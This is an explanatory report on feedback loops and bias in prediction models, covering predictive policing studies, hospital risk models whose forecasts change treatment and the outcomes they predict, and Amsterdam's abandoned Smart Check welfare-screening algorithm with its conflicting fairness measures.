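That result shows software copying an existing bias, which does not require a feedback loop. To study the loop, Lum and Isaac assumed, rather than measured, a 20 percent increase in recorded crime wherever the software sent officers. The algorithm then predicted with steadily greater confidence that crime was concentrated in those places.

Critics objected that PredPol did not predict drug crime. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) replies that the researchers chose drugs because health surveys measure drug use independently of the police. That is a good reason, but it also means they tested the method on a crime that police mostly discover themselves. The feedback loop should be weaker for burglary, which victims usually report.

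Semsar and colleagues used Baltimore's crime records to compare PredPol's method with hot spots policing, the older practice of sending officers to places with many recent crimes. They simulated 300 days from January 2019 under eight sets of conditions, varying the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents' reports counted. Each simulated officer had a 50 percent chance of detecting a given crime in their neighbourhood, so two officers there had a 75 percent chance.

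Over the whole period, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios. In five, it also had the smallest gap between the average police presence in Black and white neighbourhoods. But its patrols became more unevenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight scenarios, compared with six for hot spots policing based on a month of data and three for the version based on a year. By the last day, hot spots policing based on a year of data was detecting the most crime in six scenarios. A city that ran a short trial might therefore choose PredPol and later find that hot spots policing would have worked better in the long run.

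The direction of the bias depended on which crimes PredPol used as data. Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, and towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios when it used all crimes.

Semsar and colleagues did not run the simulation past 300 days, so any claim that PredPol does worse in the long run is an extrapolation. They also treated the police database as a complete list of crimes and assumed that patrols never prevent any. The second assumption matters a lot because a patrol that deters burglars leaves fewer burglaries to record, which counteracts the feedback loop.

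### What happened on real streets

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler) analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day officers received one of two maps, chosen at random, with 20 boxes to patrol. PredPol's algorithm produced one map and a police analyst produced the other. The officers did not know which map they had. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days with the algorithm's map and days with the analyst's.

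Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on days when the algorithm chose them. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the higher crime rate in those boxes, since arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third. But if the crime count includes offences that officers discovered, patrols could have raised both the crime and arrest counts.

Two of the three researchers co-founded PredPol, although the random assignment limits how much that could affect the result. A bigger limitation is that the trial shows only that the algorithm did not skew arrests more than the analysts' maps did, and both could have been biased. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a slow feedback loop, because the two groups shared data, as in an A/B test of a recommender. Crimes recorded on an algorithm day could inform the analyst's map the next day. The algorithm used reports of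 burglary, car theft and theft from cars, for which the loop should be weakest.

Jabri compared boxes that officers received with similar boxes that they did not. In November 2019 the force added two kinds of burglary to the crimes it used for prediction, which changed the boxes on the officers' maps. PredPol's software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, which made the comparison possible. Serious property and violent crime was nearly 30 percent lower in boxes that officers received, and it did not appear to move to neighbouring boxes. There was weaker evidence that traffic incidents increased, as one would expect if officers find more offences where they patrol.

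Calls about gunshots also roughly doubled. The software used these calls as an input, so the patrols were probably generating data that would bring more patrols. But other serious crimes fell by about five times as much, which would have lowered the boxes' scores. On balance, this loop would move patrols around rather than keep them in one place. It might also withdraw them from streets where they were preventing crime.

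The racial effects were less reassuring than in Los Angeles. Arrests for serious violent crime in the boxes and the area around them fell among white people but not among Black people. Jabri had no data on where officers went, so had to infer it from the maps.

The runaway loop has been proved to occur in the urn model, and it appears in simulations that assume patrols find crime but do not deter it. In the field, Jabri observed single steps of the loop, some reinforcing and some self-correcting. Neither field study followed patrols and records through enough rounds to show a runaway loop or rule one out.

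Predictions can also fail because nobody uses them. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, a 2023 investigation by The Markup, checked 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.5 percent, matched a crime of the predicted type that someone later reported. Any method would have scored badly, because the software made about 80 predictions a day in a town that never recorded more than 22 crimes in one day. A fairer test would have compared the predictions with an analyst's choices. But Plainfield's officers said they never used the predictions to direct patrols, so the system, which cost the town $20,500 for the first year, could neither prevent crime nor create a feedback loop.

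### The case for prediction

According to Criminal Legal News' *Predictive Policing Doesn't Reduce Crime, Does Increase Targeting Vulnerable Communities*, PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, argued that the software directed scarce officers to the neighbourhoods most at risk. The company also stressed that it used no data on race, but this is a weak defence in a segregated city, where a person's address reveals a lot about their race. In *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021), The Markup reported persistent racial and income disparities in 5.9 million PredPol predictions. Those disparities alone do not prove the predictions were wrong, since victims of crime are not evenly spread either.

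A better defence is to compare the software with what police would do without it. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the law professor Elizabeth Joh pointed out that policing has always relied heavily on officers' discretion. In the Baltimore simulation, hot spots policing produced feedback loops too, which supports this argument. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (July 2026) calls careful forms of prediction a natural extension of hot spots policing, which has strong evidence behind it.

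Andrew Ferguson, another law professor at the workshop, would exclude from the data minor disorder offences and crimes that police discover themselves. This is simpler than correcting the records and removes the most direct source of the loop, but the data would still reflect differences in how often residents call the police.

A city can also respond to a prediction without sending police. In Newark, New Jersey, an analysis linked gun violence to the surroundings of small grocery shops, and a community project installed lighting. The National Academies report that some violent crime then fell, but there was no comparison group, so the lighting may not be the reason. Lighting does not generate crime records as patrols do, so it cannot feed the loop.

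### What police forces and legislators have done

In a 2014 survey quoted in Motherboard's *Minority Retort*, 38 percent of American police departments said they already used predictive policing, and 70 percent expected to use it within five years. Oakland turned PredPol down, and the nearby cities of Richmond and Milpitas ended their contracts. Plainfield and Elgin, Illinois, later stopped using it. Santa Cruz in California, an early customer, banned predictive policing in 2020.

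Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. The Markup reports that SoundThinking, another police technology company, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but SoundThinking said it had not bought the prediction code. SoundThinking had already acquired a rival system, HunchLab, in 2018. Speakers at the National Academies workshop noted that police now avoid the term "predictive policing". The speakers expected prediction to become one feature of larger software packages, which would make it harder for outsiders to evaluate.

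Legislators have concentrated on predictions about people. The EU's AI Act bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime, but it does not extend this ban to predictions about places. In the United States, prediction continues in new forms. Techdirt described reporting in September 2026 that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

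British police forces have relied partly on ethics committees to review predictive models, but a committee is a weak safeguard if it waits for someone else to identify a problem. *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026), written for the rights organisation Liberty, describes models that Avon and Somerset Police and Bristol City Council used to score individuals' risk. The database covered more than 90 percent of Bristol's population. Two of the models ran for years before the authorities shut them down as inaccurate. The police said that they had an ethics group to review such systems, but a 2023 records request revealed that it had never met, because no model had raised "potential ethical issues".

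The British government has since created a body called Police.AI, and Cardoso wants it to have real regulatory powers. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced on 4 November that an independent watchdog would oversee current and future police technologies. Three weeks later, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee (2026) opened an inquiry into technology in policing.

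Several speakers at the National Academies workshop wanted an American agency to test police software before forces adopt it, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. Such a test could catch poor accuracy, but a feedback loop develops only after patrols begin, so a regulator would also need continuing records of where officers went and which crimes they discovered themselves. These records may be hard to get. When The Markup asked 38 American departments for patrol data, only Plainfield provided more than one day's worth.

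## Hospital risk predictions that change treatment

Hospitals use prediction models to estimate how likely a patient is to die, to develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to an infection) or to recover well from an operation. Doctors may then treat the patient differently, which can change the outcome. A forecast may come true because doctors acted on it, or turn out wrong because the treatment it prompted worked, so a model's accuracy in use is a poor guide to whether it helps patients.

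### A harmful forecast that comes true

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proved that a model can harm patients and still predict well afterwards. Hospitals mostly judge models by discrimination, which is how well a model separates patients who will have an outcome from those who won't. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve). For predictions of survival, the AUC is the probability that the model gave a random patient who survived a better forecast than a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Researchers much less often check calibration, which is whether predicted probabilities match what happens.

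In van Amsterdam and colleagues' main example, a medical centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It decides to treat only those with the longest expected survival, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and in this example slow-growing ones do not respond at all, so the centre has stopped treating the only patients it was helping.

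The figures below are invented, with 100 patients in each group.

| | Before: radiotherapy for everyone | After: radiotherapy for slow tumours only |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors with fast tumours | 40 | 25 |
| Share of survivors who had slow tumours | 60/100 = 60% | 60/85 = 71% |
| Share of those who died who had fast tumours | 60/100 = 60% | 75/115 = 65% |
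| AUC (the average of the two shares) | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Fifteen more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises because the two groups' chances of dying are now further apart. A team that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

A calibration check would detect a change, since the model predicted 40 percent survival for fast tumours and only 25 percent of those patients survived. But if the centre then retrains the model on the new records, the model will predict 25 percent and reach a stable point, where its predictions match its own data.

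The proof covers a simple setting with one treatment, one outcome and two groups of patients. Doctors must have treated everyone or no one before the model arrived, they must treat only one group afterwards, and the mix of patients must stay the same. Under these assumptions a change in the AUC does show whether the model did harm, but its meaning depends on what doctors did before and whom they treat now:

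| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good forecast | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Only patients with a good forecast | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Only patients with a bad forecast | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Only patients with a bad forecast | Harm | Benefit |

Few real hospitals treat everyone or no one, so most can't look up the answer in the table. But the table does show why a rule such as "investigate if the AUC falls" is unsafe. In numerical experiments, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1, even without unusually strong treatment effects. Models with a high AUC on past data could also be harmful.

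Under the same assumptions, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has changed no outcomes. Calibration beforehand means that the model's forecast for each group equals that group's survival rate under the old treatment, and calibration afterwards means that the same forecast equals the survival rate under the new treatment. The two rates must therefore be equal, so either doctors treat the group as they did before, or the change in treatment makes no difference to survival.

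Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because treatments affect more than the outcome the model predicts. If the centre had withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients with slow tumours instead, survival would have stayed at 60 and 40 percent and the model would have remained calibrated, but 100 patients would have avoided the side effects.

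### How likely is this in practice?

Doctors sometimes withhold treatment because of a poor prognosis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, which are meant to spare patients with poor prospects from futile treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case involving ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10 percent. A model predicts 9 percent for a patient with lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. After the model is retrained on such cases, it predicts 0 percent for similar patients. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save them, but the hospital would not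 find out because it never gives them the treatment.

Even a correct forecast can keep doctors from learning whether it was right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes forecasts that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If a forecast of death leads doctors to withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the death seems to confirm the forecast, but they would have seen the same result if treatment could have saved the patient.

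These examples are mostly hypothetical. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics at Edinburgh, said that Britain's National Health Service did not yet use such models widely. He considered the problem less acute for the diagnostic software it does use, because a scan shows a condition the patient already has. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon at the same university, gave a plausible example in which a hospital might buy a tool to find patients who need intensive rehabilitation after knee surgery, then run short of money and reserve the rehabilitation for those with the best forecasts. The other patients would then recover slowly, as predicted.

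### A useful warning that looks wrong

When doctors give extra treatment to patients at high risk, a good model can appear to fail. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, which keep many patients' blood pressure from dropping, so the warnings for these patients look like false positives in the records.

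Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and treatment prevents 30 of the 50 cases that would otherwise occur among those flagged. These numbers are also invented.

| | If nobody acts on the warnings | If doctors treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cases among the 100 flagged patients | 50 | 20 |
| Cases among the other 900 | 45 | 45 |
| Share of warnings that come true | 50% | 20% |
| Share of cases that the model flagged | 53% | 31% |
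| AUC | 0.74 | 0.61 |

The model is equally good in both columns, but a hospital that sees only the second might switch it off and have 30 more cases for every 1,000 patients. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) found similar distortions in simulations in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When a model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the share of its warnings that came true appeared about 65 percent lower than it really was, and the share of cases it flagged appeared about 40 percent lower, both in relative terms.

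Retraining can undo the benefit. Suppose the hospital in the invented example flags anyone whose predicted risk is above 30 percent. In the new records, only 20 percent of the 100 flagged patients became cases, so the retrained model does not flag similar patients. Half of those patients then become cases, the next model flags similar patients again, and the cycle repeats.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) proved that this can happen even when doctors adjust treatment gradually as predicted risk rises, rather than at a cutoff. In the paper's analysis, each new model learns only from the latest round of patients. If an extra point of predicted risk leads to treatment that lowers the real risk by a point or more, the forecasts end up alternating between two values.

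If doctors respond less strongly to the predictions, successive models can settle on a stable value. For example, if the untreated risk is 50 percent and each point of predicted risk prompts treatment that lowers the real risk by 0.6 points, successive models predict 50, 20, 38 and 27 percent, and eventually about 31 percent. That last forecast is accurate only because it includes the effect of the treatment it prompts. A doctor who takes it as the risk without treatment will underestimate the danger by 19 points. Liley and colleagues compare this to a health service that vaccinates widely against flu, sees few cases and concludes that it no longer needs to vaccinate.

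### Simulations of retraining

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) used intensive care records from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems to estimate how much damage retraining could do. They changed some recorded deaths to survivals, as if doctors had acted on a model's warning and saved the patient. They set the model to flag 90 percent of the patients who would die, and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged.

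Even when warnings saved only 5 percent of the correctly flagged patients, one retraining cut specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 and the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Among 1,000 survivors, false alarms would rise from 560 to 730. This effect is surprisingly large for so few changed records, but part of it may be chance, since specificity fluctuated a lot between rounds. The simulation also assumed that 1 percent of the patients whom the model correctly judged safe died because staff neglected them. Averaged over all rounds, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48. It fell only a little further, to 0.41, when warnings saved half of the flagged patients.

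An older model can cause the same problem in a new one. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that used a model to prevent kidney injury and later built another to predict death. The new model's specificity was 8 to 15 percent lower than it would otherwise have been because use of the kidney model had saved some patients. In the published version of the study, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, two models running at the same time each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent, since treatment prompted by one can make the other's prediction out of date.

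*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated the self-fulfilling case. In the simulation, whenever the model wrongly predicted death, doctors switched the patient to palliative care and the patient died. The model's false positive rate started at 20 percent and rose with each update, while the AUC stayed stable. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, and the ranking hardly changed even as more patients fell on the wrong side of the cutoff.

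Adam and colleagues call this a worst case. About 10 percent of the patients in their records died, so if doctors believed every false alarm, the first version alone would raise deaths from 100 to 280 per 1,000 patients, an increase a hospital would surely notice. In the simulations, the rise was considerably slower when doctors sometimes overruled the model. Updating the model only on patients it had not predicted would die also worked well.

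Never retraining a model is also risky, because patients and practices change for reasons other than the model's predictions. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. Over six simulated years, its average AUC was 0.875 without updates and about 0.89 with regular retraining. Adam and colleagues found that a model trained on data up to 1997 and never updated did worse than one updated on clean data, but better than one updated on data that its own forecasts had distorted. Whether retraining helps depends on why the data have changed.

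### What sepsis alerts have achieved

Sepsis alerts provide the most evidence from real hospitals, because early antibiotics can save lives and hospitals already record how quickly patients get them. The results vary widely. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that in independent testing, the widely used Epic Sepsis Model flagged only 33 percent of sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of its alerts were correct.

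Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that successful treatment could partly explain results like these, but it can't explain most of the shortfall here. If the model had really flagged two thirds of cases rather than one third, doctors would have had to prevent three quarters of the cases among flagged patients, which is implausible.

Another alert, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), has a better record. In a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. But clinicians chose which alerts to act on. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* rates the study at serious risk of bias, because clinicians probably respond faster on well-staffed shifts and to patients who are more obviously ill. Better staffing would exaggerate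 the alert's benefit and sicker patients would mask some of it, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

A study of a deep learning alert for emergency department nurses avoided this problem by comparing all sepsis patients before and after the alert was introduced. According to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*, sepsis deaths fell by 1.9 percentage points, and staff compliance with the recommended treatment steps rose by 5 percentage points. The researchers adjusted for the mix of patients, the season and existing trends, but other changes in care during the same period could still have contributed.

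Only random assignment can rule out such changes, and few studies have used it. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that three of 11 studies measured effects on real care. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68 percent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had the alert, compared with about 60 percent when they did not. Faster treatment is encouraging, but it does not show that more patients survived.

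SCREEN, one of two larger trials that did measure deaths, tested a simple alert based on a standard checklist of warning signs, with no machine learning. Among about 60,000 ward patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15 percent lower, in relative terms, when staff could see the alert, according to results published in the medical journal JAMA in December 2024.

The other trial, CONCERN, tested a machine learning system that infers nurses' worry about a patient from patterns in their notes. The results, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, also covered about 60,000 hospital stays. The risk of death was about 36 percent lower with the system, which is a very large effect for a warning and needs replication. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were about 25 percent more common, although the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses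 (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed them among the harms the system should reduce. The extra transfers may well be how the system saved lives, so a hospital that judged it by transfers alone might have abandoned it.

CONCERN could also create a feedback loop. If a warning leads nurses to check a patient more often, they will write more notes, which could raise the patient's score further.

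### Randomised deployment

The SCREEN trial shows how a hospital can test a model while introducing it. According to *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, 45 wards in five hospitals began with a masked alert, which the software calculated but did not show to staff. Every two months, five more wards, chosen at random, began showing the alert, until all 45 did. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, assigns wards instead of patients because staff who see alerts for some patients may start treating the others differently too.

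During the masked phase, the hospital also learns what happens to high-risk patients when nobody sees their scores, so it can measure the model's real accuracy and collect undistorted data for retraining. Liley and colleagues propose keeping such a group permanently by randomly selecting patients whose scores are never calculated.

If the model works, withholding its warnings will harm some patients. In the invented sepsis example, withholding them from a random tenth of the 1,000 patients would leave about ten high-risk patients unflagged and cause about three extra cases. Ansari and colleagues consider this hard to justify once warnings are part of normal care. It is easier to defend during a staged introduction, when most wards would have to wait for the software anyway.

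Trials are also slow and expensive. SCREEN planned to include 65,250 patients over about two years. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that patients, treatments and the model may have changed by the time a trial ends, and that results from one hospital may not apply to another. A hospital can't run a new trial for every update, but it could run one before adopting a model and repeat it after a major change in the model or in treatment.

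### Recording treatment and correcting for it

Between trials, hospitals need to know which forecasts staff saw and how they responded. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking the patients whom predictions affect. These records help explain a fall in accuracy. If staff usually follow the warnings and fewer flagged patients fall ill, the fall may mean the model is working, but successful treatment can't be the reason if staff ignore the warnings.

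A hospital can use the records to leave affected patients out of retraining, but it then loses data on the patients who matter most. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving these patients less statistical weight, which also reduces the useful data. In Vaid and colleagues' simulations, neither removing the patients nor giving the model data on which forecasts staff had acted on fully restored its performance.

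Ansari and colleagues instead estimate what would have happened without the model. They calculate how many cases the warnings prevented by multiplying the number of additional treatments by the effect of each. In the invented example, the warnings led to 100 more treatments, each lowering the risk by 30 percentage points, so they prevented 30 cases. Adding these to the 20 cases among flagged patients gives 50, which brings the share of correct warnings back to its true value of 50 percent.

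The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. If the treatment were useless and only 20 percent of warnings were correct, a hospital that assumed a 30-point benefit would calculate that 50 percent were correct and keep a poor model. The estimate should come from a trial if possible, since doctors' ordinary records show who received a treatment but not always why. The method also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts and makes one prediction per patient.

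A more basic remedy is to predict each patient's outcome with and without the treatment. In the radiotherapy example, the model would predict 60 percent survival for slow tumours either way, but for fast tumours it would predict 40 percent with treatment and 25 percent without. The centre could then see which patients benefit. Balcarcel and colleagues favour this approach where the data allow it. It needs a lot of detailed data, preferably from randomised trials, and many treatments have never had a trial large enough to show who benefits most.

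### Regulators' rules for changing models

Medical regulators traditionally approve a fixed product, so a model that its maker keeps retraining does not fit their procedures. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the updates described in it without seeking approval each time. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the planned changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

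Van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed the FDA's earlier principles and a paper by the European Medicines Agency. Both call for monitoring after release, but they concentrate on predictive performance. If a plan allowed only updates with a stable or rising AUC, the harmful radiotherapy model would pass and the useful sepsis warning might not. Regulators could instead require companies to report treatments and outcomes for each main patient group, including patients who lose a treatment because of the model. Comparing outcomes before and after an update gives weaker evidence than a trial, but it would have exposed the 15 extra deaths in the radiotherapy example.

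Hospitals can adopt some safeguards themselves. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a guide to software that analyses tissue samples, recommends finding out why performance has changed before retraining. It also recommends that hospitals set limits in advance for suspending a model, and have a named person approve each update and a plan for returning to the previous version. Restoring an old version works less well for models that guide treatment, because patient records will still contain the effects of the newer version.

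## Amsterdam's trial of an algorithm to screen welfare applications

A prediction model can fail even when nobody reacts to it, because the people it is used on may differ from those in its training data. Amsterdam had this problem with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city tested the model for bias, corrected it and piloted it on real applicants in 2023. The pilot showed a bias in the opposite direction, so the city abandoned the project.

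### What the city wanted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and may pass it to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted an algorithm, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first check, so that investigators would look into fewer applications and find errors in a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

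The city had good reason to be careful, since the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 over the childcare benefits scandal. Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that lets staff see how much each feature adds to a score. Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

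Amsterdam also consulted its data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved. The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, objected. The city dropped age and some other variables in response, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project, arguing that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

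### Three rounds of results

The city measured bias by the false positive share, which is the proportion of all people in a group whom the model wrongly flags. It chose this measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff investigated the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which few organisations do before they replace people with software.

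| | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model, in tests | Reweighted model, in the live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often, and non-Western applicants almost twice as often as Western ones | Almost no difference | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often |
| Gender | Wrongly flagged women more often | Wrongly flagged men 14% more often | Little change | Wrongly flagged women 22% more often |

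To correct the first model, the city reweighted the training data, giving some records more influence than others. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula. Each record's weight is the expected share of records with the same group and outcome, if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual share.

Suppose that the data contain 500 Western and 500 non-Western applicants, and that past investigators found problems with 200 of the Western applicants and 300 of the non-Western ones. If group and outcome were unrelated, each group would have 250 applicants with problems. A Western applicant with a problem therefore counts as 250/200 = 1.25 people, and a non-Western one as 250/300 = 0.83. For applicants without a problem, the weights are swapped, with 0.83 for Western applicants and 1.25 for non-Western ones. Both groups then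 have a problem rate of 50 percent in the weighted data, so the model is less likely to treat features common among non-Western applicants as signs of a problem.

In tests, the reweighted model looked fair and 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city used it on nearly 1,600 incoming applications from June to August 2023. The number of investigations rose, but the chance that an investigation would find something hardly changed.

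The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports gives a more detailed account, based on the city's own figures broken down by group. It also reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' check during the pilot, although the Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. If the model did replace the check, the city could compare its performance only with that of caseworkers at another time. The accounts agree that the city could not rule out discrimination.

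In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council agreed with his decision in April 2024. The city estimates that the work cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Why the model flagged too many people

The base rate is the share of a population that has what a test looks for. Smart Check was trained on records of about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of them labelled "worth investigating". Caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of all applicants.

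This difference greatly changes what a flag means. If a test catches a share s of the applications with problems and wrongly flags a share f of the others, and the base rate is b, then the share of its flags that are right is

s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose that a test catches 70 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent, and that 1,000 people apply.

| Base rate | Applications with a problem | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
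|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 350 | 150 | 70% |
| 7% | 70 | 49 | 279 | 15% |
| 3% | 30 | 21 | 291 | 7% |

The test is equally good in all three rows, but at a base rate of 7 percent it flags 328 people, while caseworkers would have flagged about 70. The last row may be closer to the truth. If caseworkers flag 7 percent of applications and more than half of the resulting investigations find nothing, the known rate of problems is about 3 percent, which matches the Participation Council's figure. Nobody systematically investigated the applications that caseworkers let through, so the real rate could be higher.

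A model's scores need the same correction. If a score of 0.56 meant a 56 percent chance of a problem when half of the records had one, it would mean only about a 9 percent chance when 7 percent of them did. For the threshold to still mean a 56 percent chance, the city would have had to raise it to about 0.94.

Lighthouse Reports considers this part of the failure easy to fix with a higher threshold. That would reduce the number of investigations, but the model would also miss more problems. If a higher threshold caught 30 percent of problems and wrongly flagged 2 percent of other applicants, the model would flag about 40 of every 1,000 applicants, roughly half of them correctly, and miss 49 of the 70 problems.

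A threshold also can't correct for how the training cases were chosen. Caseworkers had already found most of these people suspicious, so the model learned to distinguish between suspicious applications but then had to screen ordinary ones. The data covered only cases that officials had looked into, just as police patrol records cover only crimes in the places officers patrol.

### Why fairness measures conflict

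Amsterdam could have measured fairness in several other ways. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first model:

| Measure | What it compares | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Share of the whole group that it wrongly flags | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Share wrongly flagged among people with no problem | 25.9% | 43.9% |
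| False discovery rate | Share of the group's flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The figures also imply that the base rates differed. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of applicants labelled as having no problem. By this calculation, officials labelled about 47 percent of Dutch and 60 percent of non-Dutch applicants in these data as having a problem.

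When problems are more common in one group than in another, even a model that is equally accurate for both looks unfair on some measures. Suppose that in each group a model catches 70 percent of problems and wrongly flags 30 percent of applicants without problems. Of the applicants it flags, 33 percent of the Dutch and 22 percent of the non-Dutch would have no problems. It would also wrongly flag 16 percent of all Dutch applicants but 12 percent of all non-Dutch applicants, so it would fail the city's test. To pass by raising the non-Dutch share to 16 percent, it would have to flag 40 percent of non-Dutch applicants without problems, compared with 30 percent of Dutch ones.

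No adjustment can remove the conflict, because an imperfect model cannot have the same catch rate, false positive rate and false discovery rate in two groups with different base rates. The city chose its measure after considering how needless investigations affect people, which is a better reason than mathematical convenience. The choice between false positive share and false positive rate also matters less in live use, where the two are almost equal because nearly everyone has done nothing wrong.

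Correcting one disparity can worsen another. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting by nationality widened the gap. The city had not checked for this. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could be fair to migrants as a whole but unfair to migrant women.

Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* reports on a study that Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven, wrote for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. She concludes that fairness measures can show how large a difference between groups is but not whether it is justified, which is the legal question. The differences found in Smart Check's results therefore did not prove that it discriminated, and finding none would not have proved that it was lawful.

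### What reversed the bias?

Nobody has fully explained why the bias changed direction. A threshold that is too low explains why there were too many flags, but not who received them. The lower base rate doesn't explain the reversal by nationality either. In the test data, equal false positive shares meant a higher false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants, because a smaller share of them had no problem. If those rates had carried over to the pilot, non-Dutch applicants would have fared worse again.

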